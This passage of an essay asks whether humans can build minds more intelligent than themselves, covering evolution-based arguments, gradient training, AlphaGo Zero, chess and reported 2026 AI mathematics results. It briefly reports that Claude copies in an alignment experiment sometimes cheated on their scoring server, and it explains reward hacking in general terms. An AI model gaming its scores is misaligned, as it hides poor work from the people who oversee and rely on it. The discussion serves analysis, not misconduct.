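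Pre-training may not always be essential, because Medvedev and colleagues proved in 2025 that weak-to-strong generalization can occur even in very simple networks with random internal features. But for language models, these experiments mostly show that a weak judge can steer an ability the model already has, and they don't show that the judge could have produced it.

Better methods can recover much more of the gap, at least on familiar tasks. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports almost no loss from using a weak teacher if researchers first estimate which of its labels to trust. In Anthropic's experiment *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days refining earlier methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap between two small language models. Nine copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem, sharing findings and code. They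 recovered 97 percent after five more days, according to NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Claude achieves 97% success rate in automated AI alignment research*. The copies worked for a total of about 800 hours, at $22 an hour.

The improvement did not carry over equally well to other tasks. The best method recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics but only 47 percent in coding. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gains vanished in production. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) describes a similar problem with models that learn to predict which answers people prefer. A model that did well on the kind of preferences it had learned from could lose its advantage on other kinds.

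The copies of Claude had a server that scored their ideas, a great advantage that people would lack in judging a superior mind. The server could calculate the gap only because the researchers already had the correct answers, so nobody could build one in the same way for questions that no human can answer or check. Anthropic notes that the copies sometimes found unexpected ways to cheat on the score, and concludes that the main bottleneck for this kind of research is now designing good evaluations.

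More people can make up for random mistakes in judgement, which tend to cancel out, but not for a mistake that everybody makes. So a blind spot that all humans share, in a domain with no checkable signal, could meet the second and third conditions. It would stop people from designing a more intelligent mind only if it affected abilities that such a mind must have, and if those abilities never came with success in domains people can check. People can also look for indirect signals, such as whether a machine's advice leads to predictions that later come true. The possibility of a shared blind spot makes recognition a better candidate than attention or self-understanding, though so far there is more evidence of bias in judging particular things than of a general inability to recognise better minds.

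### An idea that nobody can name

The remaining possibility is cognitive closure, meaning that humans lack a concept they could never form. Nobody could describe such a concept, so nobody could test for it directly. Whenever a proposal failed, someone could reply that the missing concept must be a different one.

Success by any method would refute the hypothesis, but failure is only weak evidence for it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that humans lack a necessary concept, and a 50 percent chance that they will still be failing in 30 years if they lack no such concept. After 30 years of failure, that person should raise their estimate from 10 percent to only about 18 percent. The evidence would be stronger if people had tried many unrelated methods with vast resources and all of them had stopped at the same level.

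A missing capacity can also leave a recognisable pattern of failures. Halford and colleagues describe young children who can grasp that an object looks white, or that it looks blue, but not that the colour they see depends on whether they look through a blue filter. Children of this age also have trouble seeing that a bowl of mixed fruit must contain more fruit than apples, or that red is above blue if red is above green and green is above blue. These tasks have little in common except that each requires relating three things at once. Halford predicted in 1993 that children who could do such tasks would also be able to consider both weight and distance on a balance, and a 1996 study by Harper confirmed this.

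Psychologists could look for similar patterns in adults by searching for problems from unrelated fields that share some abstract feature and that everybody fails at the same point, whatever their training. But the psychologists would probably need some grasp of that feature to find it, since adults can see what young children are missing because adults have it themselves.

A machine might be able to do the same for adults. Suppose it used a concept that no human could learn, and made accurate predictions that nobody could make without that concept. This would be good evidence of a gap in human thought. But if people had built the machine, and it was more intelligent than they were in nearly all domains, they would not have needed the concept to design a mind more intelligent than their own.

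## Does making a mind require understanding it?

Evolution produced human minds without understanding anything. R. B. MacKenzie, an early critic of Darwin, thought this made the theory absurd. He complained in 1868 that, if Darwin was right, to make even a perfect machine "it is not requisite to know how to make it". In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, the philosopher Dennett (2009) accepts this remark as a good description of what Darwin discovered. On The Technium, Kelly likewise calls natural selection "a very dumb process governed by the single yes/no of death", and counts the human mind as something it made that exceeds it.

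So a mind can arise without anyone understanding it. People might still need to understand minds to make one, if they cannot run a process that works without understanding.

### What evolution's success shows

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two arguments from evolution. The first is that evolution's production of human intelligence suggests the problem is not extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. The second is that engineers can copy evolution's method by varying artificial minds on fast computers and selecting the best. Both arguments concern only human-level machines, so extending them to more intelligent machines requires a further argument.

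The argument that engineers will find some method depends on a separate reason to be confident in engineers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone confident enough in them would not need to mention evolution.

To test the argument for copying evolution, they estimated how much computing it would take. They started with the 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time, gave each the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to allow for other animals, which makes 10²⁵ neurons. Engineers would have to simulate all of these over a billion years of evolution, and they would want to finish within a year. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 calculations for each second of the neuron's life. The computer would therefore have to perform

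10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷ calculations per second.

Shulman and Bostrom get a range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ with cruder or more detailed models of neurons, though the lower end seems to be nearer 10³⁴ by their own figures. The most powerful supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years, and at that rate it would take about 140 years to get from 10¹⁶ to 10³⁷.

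Engineers could avoid much of this work, because evolution is a wasteful way to produce intelligence. Much of natural selection has little to do with intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom say engineers might reduce the work by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, and that they have no good way to tell which. The project would be easy at the high end of that range but hopeless at the low end, so the argument for copying evolution was inconclusive.

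Their other caution applies to both arguments. Suppose evolution produces human-level intelligence on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had succeeded, just as they would if it succeeded nearly everywhere. This is a selection effect, because nobody is around to observe the failures. The fact that humans evolved may therefore be very weak evidence of how hard it was for evolution to produce human-level intelligence.

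How strong this evidence is depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom use the example of a fair coin toss that creates 10 people in numbered rooms if it lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails. Someone finds that they are in room 7. On the Self-Sampling Assumption, they should reason as if they were a random pick from all the people who exist. Their chance of being in room 7 is 1 in 10 after heads and 1 in 1,000 after tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so the odds return to even.

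The Self-Indication Assumption, applied to planets, makes it overwhelmingly likely that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because many more observers would then exist. This conclusion would hold despite almost any evidence to the contrary, which is a good reason to be suspicious of the assumption. People who use only the Self-Sampling Assumption have to look for features of evolutionary history that the selection effect does not guarantee.

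One such feature is intelligence in animals that are not our ancestors. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a worm-like creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses, crows and elephants have since evolved learning, memory and tool use separately from us. Human observers would exist even if none of these animals did, so it probably didn't take extraordinary luck for evolution to get from simple nervous systems to brains like a crow's. This doesn't show how much luck it took to produce nervous systems at all, or to get from a crow's level of intelligence to ours.

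The timing of evolution gives some evidence about that last stage. A step is "hard" if it would take longer, on average, than a planet stays habitable. Robin Hanson compared hard steps to locks that a burglar has to open by trial and error within an hour, when we hear only about the burglars who succeed. One lock might take 100 hours on average and another a million years, but in the successful burglaries both will have taken about the same share of the hour, because a burglar who spent longer on either would have failed. The time left over at the end should be about as long. The Earth will probably stay habitable for roughly another billion years, so any hard steps in our past should be very roughly a billion years apart.

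Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step probably occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If there were five hard steps in all and the last fell within that period, the chance that another did too is about half of 1 percent. So the difference between humans and chimpanzees could include one fluke, but probably not a long series of them. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) proposes an alternative in which there were no hard steps.

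### How training searches

Turing (1950) proposed building a machine that learns because writing the whole program by hand would take too long. He could write about a thousand binary digits of program a day, and he thought a machine that could pass for human in conversation might need about a billion. Sixty programmers would need fifty years to write that much, provided they made no mistakes. He suggested writing a simple program like a child's mind, teaching it, and then trying other versions to see which learned best. He compared changes to the program with mutations, and the experimenter's judgement with natural selection. But he expected the process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness doesn't have to wait for a random improvement.

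Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. He added that the teacher will often know very little about what is going on inside the machine.

Modern developers train neural networks in much this spirit. A neural network is a long formula containing adjustable numbers, its weights. Training usually starts from random weights and then repeats the same steps:

1. Put an example into the network and see what comes out.
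2. Score the output.
3. Calculate, for every weight, whether a slight increase would make the score better or worse.
4. Move every weight slightly in the direction that makes it better.

A network with one weight, w, is enough to show how this works. Suppose it multiplies whatever it receives by w, and that for an input of 2 the right output is 6. The score is the square of the error, so lower is better. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, the error is 4 and the score is 16. The slope of the score, meaning how fast it rises as w increases, is 2 × (2w − 6) × 2, which is −16. Each round moves w by a small fraction of the slope, here 0.05, in the opposite direction:

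new w = w − 0.05 × slope.

| Round | w | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 2.00 | 16.00 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 3.60 | 5.76 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 2.57 | 5.14 | 0.75 |

The weight gets closer to 3. Anybody can see why 3 is right here, but the procedure doesn't use that knowledge. It works the same way with billions of weights when nobody knows what each one does, so the developers understand the search very well without understanding the weights it finds.

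Training also avoids much of evolution's waste. Mutations are random, and most are useless or harmful, whereas the slope shows which way to move each weight. Calculating the slopes for all the weights together takes only a few times as long as running the network once. This is one of the savings that Shulman and Bostrom could not quantify.

The first phase of training scores a language model on how much probability it gave to the word that actually came next in a text, usually one written by people. A perfect score would seem to make the model a perfect imitator of people, so any ability beyond theirs would have to come from somewhere else.

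### Playing against itself

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go. AlphaGo had begun by learning from human games. A year later DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which used none. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains how AlphaGo Zero improved.

For any position, the program's neural network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. At first both are useless because the network's weights are random. Before each move, the program looks ahead by playing out 1,600 short continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It tries moves more often if the network gives them a high probability or if they have turned out well so far. The move it chooses is usually better than the one the network rated most probable. When the game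 is over, the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the weights to bring the network's probabilities closer to the results of the look-ahead, and its estimates of who will win closer to the actual result. The look-ahead finds better moves with the improved network, and the cycle repeats.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted them more accurately than the self-taught one did, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard sequences of moves and later chose some previously unknown ones more often. It was slow to learn "ladders", a pattern of captures that human beginners learn almost at once.

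The extra ability comes from computation, as it does in the noughts-and-crosses program. The look-ahead works out some of what the rules imply, and the network stores a compressed version of the results to use in later games. In a larger AlphaGo Zero that trained for 40 days, the network had a rating of 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with look-ahead. That is a difference of more than 2,000 points, and a gap of only 200 means that the stronger player wins about three games in four.

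A program that plays itself also has the advantage of always facing an opponent of equal strength, so the results remain informative from its first random moves up to a level no human has reached. A beginner who played only against Lee Sedol would lose every game and learn little from the results. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the improvement in each round as small. The researchers at DeepMind had to define a win, but they didn't need to be able to recognise a brilliant move.

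### Pooling weak players

A network can also outperform the people it imitates for a different reason. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to predict the next move in records of online chess games between people. They trained three networks separately, on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The networks received the moves as text, without the rules or a picture of the board, and were not told how good the players were.

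The first two networks reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone whose games they had learned from, but only when the researchers set a number called the temperature close to zero. A network gives each move a probability and normally plays it that often. At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, a temperature of 0.5 changes probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent to about 66, 24 and 11 percent. Near zero, the network nearly always plays the move with the highest probability.

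A low temperature in effect lets the human players vote, and the imitator plays the most popular move. Suppose that in some position 40 players out of 100 would find the best move, and the other 60 would split evenly among six different mistakes. An imitator that matched these frequencies would find the best move 40 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that such an imitator can never outperform its best teacher if every player is equally represented in every position, because its results are the average of the players' results. At low temperature, the imitator would find the best move every time. But if the 60 players all made the same mistake, it would make that mistake every time.

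The network that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players differ less in their choices. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Moves in their data were indeed less diverse at higher ratings. Another possible explanation is that a small network that isn't shown the board cannot get much beyond 1500, whatever games it learns from.

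Pooling removes mistakes that differ from person to person. Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence of solutions that a human expert could not devise. Roughly the same is true of strong models that outperform weak teachers, because the teacher's labels seem to draw out what the model already knows. A machine that combined the best of every human expert's knowledge would still be better than any single human in nearly all domains, even if somebody had already had each of its ideas.

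### Checkable answers in mathematics and code

Since about 2024, developers have also trained language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, programming, formal logic, factual questions and games as suitable domains. A program can compare a model's numerical answer with the correct one, run its code on test cases, or verify each line of a formal proof.

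The model writes several attempts at the same problem. The checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. One common method gives each right attempt 1 and each wrong one 0, then subtracts the group's average. If 4 attempts out of 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25.

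*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports training a language model of about 4 billion weights in four ways, with different questions and kinds of reward. The model's score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 71.6 percent to between 77.6 and 81.0 percent, and its score on a test of writing short programs rose from 58.5 percent to between 78.0 and 84.2 percent. Most of the gain in mathematics came from fewer reasoning errors, and very little came from tidier presentation of the answers.

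All four versions improved by similar amounts at both mathematics and code, whichever questions they were trained on. This is encouraging evidence that training on checkable answers could carry over to other domains. It also suggests that the training may have drawn out abilities the model already had from reading human text, in which case it does not yet explain how a machine could surpass the people who wrote that text.

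*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about whether such training teaches new abilities. Models already show habits such as checking their work and going back to try another approach before they receive any of it. In one family of models, starting the answer with a word such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain. But if training only made a model more consistent, an untrained model should catch up when it gets many attempts at each problem. In the experiment with four versions, at least some of the trained models stayed ahead of the untrained one with up to 32 attempts each. However, 32 attempts is not many, and the model was small, with results that were not above human level.

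The disagreement matters less to Kelly's question than it may seem. AlphaGo Zero started with no ability to draw out and still surpassed every human player, so a search guided by a checkable score can produce new ability if it runs enough trials. Even a method that only makes a model's rare successes more common could take it past its teachers, if some of those successes were beyond any teacher.

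### Would a method that reaches human level go further?

Chalmers argued that if people create a human-level mind by what he called an "extendible" method, they should soon be able to create more intelligent ones. A method is extendible if people can easily improve it so that it yields more intelligent minds. Reproduction is not extendible, and neither is copying a brain neuron by neuron, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. He thought direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution were all likely to be extendible, since people can nearly always improve a program or run a learning process for longer.

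An extendible method leads to more intelligent minds by definition, so the argument depends on whether the method that reaches human level will be extendible. Some machine learning methods are extendible and others are not. A network that learns by imitation is like a copied brain, because the better it predicts human moves, the more it plays like a human. Pooling can make it somewhat better than its individual teachers, but the chess experiment suggests that this gain shrinks as the teachers improve. A developer who relied on imitation could therefore reach human level and get stuck slightly above it.

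This weakens Chalmers's argument that a limit just at the human level would be a strange coincidence, because a method's reliance on human examples would explain such a limit.

AlphaGo Zero's method, by contrast, was easy to extend. The researchers doubled the number of blocks in the network and trained it for 40 days instead of 3. It then beat AlphaGo Master, a program that had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0, by 89 games to 11. Whether a method can be extended past human level seems to depend on whether its score keeps rising when the machine gets better than people. A score for winning keeps rising, but a score for matching human moves falls when the machine finds a better move.

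Chalmers also allowed for methods that stop at human level but help people find another that goes further. Developers of language models already combine methods in roughly this way. Imitation brings the model to a level where it sometimes solves hard problems, and training on checkable answers can then improve it further. His premise is therefore plausible for any domain that has a suitable score, though it remains unproven elsewhere.

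### Somebody has to set up the search

Unlike evolution, AlphaGo Zero needed skilled researchers to start it. They invented the training method, drawing on decades of earlier work, and ran it on powerful computers. Silver and colleagues report that they also gave the program the complete rules and a version of the scoring system that a computer can apply to any final position, since the usual human versions are not well defined until the players have settled who holds which territory. They designed the network for a square grid and built in the fact that rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference. Their design choices greatly improved the program's rating, with a newer type of network adding over 600 points and merging two networks into one adding about 600 more.

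Chimpanzees can't do any of this. Kelly could therefore accept the points about training and say that the special ingredient is whatever lets people set up a search. Perhaps humans have enough of it to produce a Go program but too little to produce a mind better than their own in nearly all domains.

This objection is correct, but limited. Someone who sets up a search for a mind has to understand the search and choose a good way to score the results, but doesn't need to understand the mind it produces. The capacity humans lack would therefore have to be one needed to understand the search or choose the score.

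The history of Go suggests that setting up a search takes much less understanding than designing the product directly. Programmers spent years writing their own knowledge of Go into programs, often combined with some form of look-ahead, and Silver and colleagues report that the best of these reached strong amateur level. People with the same mental abilities then built a program that played far better than any human, once they had a good enough method and more computing power. If there is a threshold for making a superior Go player, reaching it evidently doesn't require being able to explain superior play.

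It is also a different kind of threshold. When people design by understanding, Chalmers's G′ (the most ability they can give to a product) probably depends on G (their own ability), because they have to work out every good idea that goes into the product. When they design by search, G′ depends mostly on the score, the method and the amount of computing. AlphaGo Zero got stronger between its third and fortieth days of training, although none of the researchers had become a better Go player. G′ might therefore stay close to zero for minds that can't set up a search, jump at the level of G where they can, and depend rather little on G after that.

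According to The New Atlantis, Chalmers said in a talk that the mind at the start of such a process need not be very smart, and that simulated evolution was the most plausible route. It is hard to say how smart that mind must be. Suppose someone gave a chimpanzee a computer with AlphaGo Zero's training program and a button to start it. If the chimpanzee pressed the button, a superhuman Go player would exist a few days later. Nobody would say that the chimpanzee had made it, because the program it was given already contained the search. But DeepMind's researchers also trained the program without intervening, so almost everything after the button press happened the same way for them.

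The example also shows that the definition of a special ingredient must exclude help that already includes a working method. Otherwise, nothing would count as lacking such an ingredient. Humans pass this stricter test for Go, since no greater intelligence gave them the method.

The ability to set up a search also doesn't seem to be a single mental component. DeepMind's researchers needed programming, mathematics, electronics and a shared store of earlier experiments. People 40,000 years ago had much the same brains and could not have done it. They could have bred dogs for cleverness, which is also design by search, although it is slow and starts with a mind that evolution had already made. Chimpanzees apparently don't even do that, probably for several reasons, including that they have no way to keep selecting for the same trait over many generations.

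Kelly's doubt still applies in a narrower form. To search for a mind that is better in nearly all domains, someone has to choose a score that leads to one, and nobody knows how to write a rule for general intelligence as they can for winning at Go. The first phase of a language model's training partly avoids this problem. Predicting text rewards any ability that helps with the prediction, from grammar to arithmetic to guessing what a character in a story wants, without anyone having to define or list these abilities. Training on many tasks with checkable answers then rewards abilities beyond those in the text. People therefore need scores that cover enough of intelligence, though they may not need to define it.

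### Where the signal runs out

Search can stall even in mathematics, where checking is easy. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, their scores all equal the group's average, so training makes none of them more or less likely. A model that solves a problem one time in five will succeed at least once in 97 percent of groups, but one that solves it one time in a million will succeed in only about one group out of 62,500. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this shortage of rewards is especially severe when a model has never met the domain or style of reasoning that a problem requires. A completely new kind of idea would be the hardest to find this way.

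Turing had noticed a related difficulty, which is that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments can't receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments allows. A child who had to discover the words of a long poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. Worked examples can help, and so can easier problems, which give a model some successes to start from. AlphaGo Zero faced gradually stronger opponents by playing against itself, but few other subjects have such a convenient way to increase the difficulty gradually.

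A machine can also pass a check without doing the task the check was meant to test. If a programmer tests a model's sorting program on three lists, the program can get full marks by storing the three answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, mentions the opposite fault, in which a model loses the mark for a correct answer because it wrote the answer in an unexpected format. According to the textbook, a reward need not be perfect, but it has to be reliable enough that a higher score means better performance on the real task. The more strongly a search optimizes for the score, the more likely it is to find a way to raise the score without doing the task better.

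In other domains there is no agreed answer to compare with. *SARL* (2026) calls this the "bottleneck of verifiability" and proposes rewarding the structure of a model's reasoning instead. Developers can also train a second network to predict which answers people prefer, but its score depends on human judgement and may stop being useful on questions people can't judge. Some signals are reliable but slow. AlphaGo Zero needed 4.9 million games to beat its predecessor. If each trial were a new company or school curriculum that took a year to show results, 4.9 million trials would take 4,900 years, even with 1,000 running at once.

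These gaps would matter less if skill acquired in domains where people can check the answers carried over to the others. *Where and What to Reward?* found that mathematics and code improved together under every kind of training. But model versions with almost identical scores in those two domains scored anywhere from 29.9 to 61.2 on one test of open-ended questions, and from 64.2 to 79.4 on another, depending on how the researchers had trained them. In small models at least, people can't count on training for what they can check to improve everything else.

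## Have humans already made minds more intelligent than themselves?

Humans have made minds more intelligent than themselves in particular domains. Machines beat every human at Go and chess, and in 2026 AI systems solved hundreds of mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for years. The evidence as of late 2026 doesn't show that humans have done this in nearly all domains at once, because experts still do better than the best AI systems on some tests.

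### Chess after Deep Blue

Kelly sees "one glimmer of promise" in Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but he doubts even that. On The Technium, he says Kasparov lost the second game because of nerves. Deep Blue made a move so good that Kasparov was certain a human was behind it, and this rattled him. Kelly concludes that Kasparov lost to an intelligence much like a human's, not a greater one.

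Kelly had a point about the match. Deep Blue won by 3½ to 2½, so Kasparov would have tied if he had scored half a point more in one game. But Deep Blue did not think much like a human. It examined about 200 million positions a second, and a person looking at one position a second would need more than six years to examine that many. A better objection is that Deep Blue, like a pocket calculator, was faster than people but not more intelligent.

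Neither objection applies to later programs. In 2006 Deep Fritz, running on a PC, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 without losing a game. A free program on a phone can now beat any human, whatever their state of mind. AlphaZero played far better than Deep Blue while examining far fewer positions a second (under 100,000), so its strength came largely from judging positions well.

People contributed less chess knowledge as the programs improved. Kelly is right that Deep Blue's programmers were not chess masters, but grandmasters advised them. AlphaZero's developers supplied only the rules, the learning method and the computers. In chess, at least, people have clearly made something more intelligent than themselves.

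In Vinding's comparison of chess ratings, the best human is only about 700 points below perfect play, which might suggest that computers can't be much better than the best human. He adds that computers took more than four decades to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion, and needed about a million times more computing power to do it. He takes this as further evidence that human ability covers a wide range.

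But 700 points is a large gap in practice. The rating system predicts that a player who is d points weaker will win this share of the available points:

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

By Vinding's figures, the best human chess player in history is rated 718 points below a perfect player and would score about 1.6 percent of the available points against one. In a hundred games, the human could expect about three draws and no wins. Vinding accepts that chess doesn't represent every ability. Mathematics is a better place to look for a human ceiling, because mathematicians can always find harder problems.

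### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line. If so, the number of primes below any given number is never far from the estimate given by a known formula.

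The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A small program called the kernel does the checking. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. The checkers accepted the proof the next day. They also confirmed that the statement it proves is the Riemann hypothesis, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof is a very good example of a checkable signal, because people who could not have found it, and cannot yet follow it, know that it is correct.

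Alpöge's own contribution seems to have been large. He worked with Claude for about six weeks, directing the search while Claude proposed and developed arguments. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he began in a simpler mathematical setting, then steered the work to another, hoping to combine two ideas there. He credits Claude with a crucial late suggestion and wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, in a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to a skilled jockey on a fast horse.

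Claude had less guidance in an earlier attempt. Anthropic reports that a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to tackle the hypothesis in the summer, and that it failed but made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of the relevant zeros lie on Riemann's line, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2 percent. Two of the company's mathematicians checked the result. Alpöge's guidance may explain why the later attempt succeeded, but so could a better model or a longer search.

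An unaided human may have been able to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof on the same day, after almost 12 years of work without AI. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, called it credible and without major gaps, though Masullo said it was not yet fit to submit. If his proof works, AI helped to solve the problem sooner, but solving it did not require a superior mind.

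The length of Alpöge's proof doesn't show that its ideas are beyond human understanding either. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team has already compressed it to about 76,000 lines. At a minute a line, a full-time reader would need about 140 years for the original but only about eight months for the shorter version. Human readers may still find the ideas hard to extract. Alpöge does not yet understand all of the proof, and the mathematician Terence Tao said in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* that mathematicians had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from it.

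### Results with less human guidance

Other results in 2026 needed less help. In August OpenAI announced that an internal version of its model Astra had solved ten major open problems. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions would cost about $2,000 at the prices of another OpenAI model. People chose the problems and wrote up the arguments with the model's help. An OpenAI researcher added that they had tried other major problems without success, so the low cost per solution partly reflects which problems the model could solve.

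In September OpenAI announced that its internal model had settled a question about the equations of fluid motion, another of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In October the company released 706 significant results at once, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. No human mathematician has produced so many so quickly.

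Google DeepMind followed on 2 December with a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. A whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. If we allow numbers of the form a + b√−5, for example, 6 is equal both to 2 × 3 and to (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down any further. An object called a class group measures how badly such a system fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted various statistics of these groups. One prediction was that, for systems built on the square root of a negative number, a class group contains on average exactly two elements whose fifth power is 1. (The element 1 is always one of them.)

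A 1971 proof implies the same prediction for third powers, but people could not even show that the average for fifth powers was finite. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) reports that the best limit dated from 2000. It allowed the average to grow roughly tenfold each time mathematicians extended the range of systems 10,000-fold. An internal version of Gemini 4, working as a team of agents called Cogentic, proved that the average is exactly 2. The mathematician Carlo Pagano was the only human collaborator. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that he guided the system, which produced the initial discovery and the later advances.

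Benchmark results are less dramatic, but AI systems achieve them without a human guide. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a test run by the research group Epoch AI, consists of very hard problems written by mathematicians who already know the answers. When it appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026, according to ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reports that the model then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before.

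Even a perfect score on such a test can't show that a machine has gone beyond what people collectively know, because somebody already knew each answer. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) describes a newer test that avoids this limitation by using 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved by August 2026. AI systems must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget.

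Machines found hundreds of new mathematical results in a few months, which suggests that the best mathematicians were not near a ceiling. It is less clear whether the machines used new ideas. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, examined OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. He told the Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, that the proof used many ideas people had already toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or "mental capacity" to put together. At first glance, he thought the proof of the full hypothesis used something completely different.

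Keating's remark about mental capacity fits the view that more intelligent minds may need only more of what human minds already have. If a machine can combine more known ideas than any mathematician can, it doesn't need a new kind of thought to prove new theorems. The best AI systems are therefore probably better than any individual human at finding proofs. Mathematicians also choose which questions are worth asking, invent concepts and explain results to each other, and the 2026 results provide much less evidence of how well machines do these things.

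### Choosing experiments in AI research

AI research is the domain closest to Kelly's question, since it is how people make better artificial minds. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts on eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The model or the expert proposed an experiment, and another AI model, which was the same for all participants, programmed it, ran it and reported the result. Each attempt could use one chip for 40 hours.

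Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each. If a model took 20 hours to match the final score that the expert needed 40 hours to reach, it got a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

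A multiplier of 2.3 means that Opus 5.5 can get as far as an expert with fewer hours of experiments, on small tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn designed to be quick to score. It doesn't mean that Opus 5.5 is 2.3 times as intelligent. People chose the problems and decided what would count as success, spending about 30 hours on each task. But the experts had the same help, including an AI programmer, so the test seems to compare fairly how well each side chose experiments. The result is good evidence that a machine can do this important part of AI research better than most of the people who do it.

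The models' submissions were not very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of them by how they related to published work, and none contained a component new to the literature. They also searched about 1,600 more experiments from the most successful attempts and found none. The experts did no better. Of their submissions, 20 percent followed an existing recipe, 72 percent combined existing parts and 8 percent modified a part. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anybody to develop a new idea, and if so, we can't use the test to judge whether the models or the experts are better at it.

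### Where people are still ahead

People seem to be better than AI models at judging which research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals and discuss their disagreements. This produced 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers clearly preferred one. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would pick it 77 percent of the time.

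The margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. The test also treats the researchers' preferred answer as correct, so a machine with better judgement than theirs would lose marks whenever it correctly disagreed. This could become a problem when machines do well on the test, but several leading models now score close to chance, and poor judgement is a more likely explanation than superior judgement.

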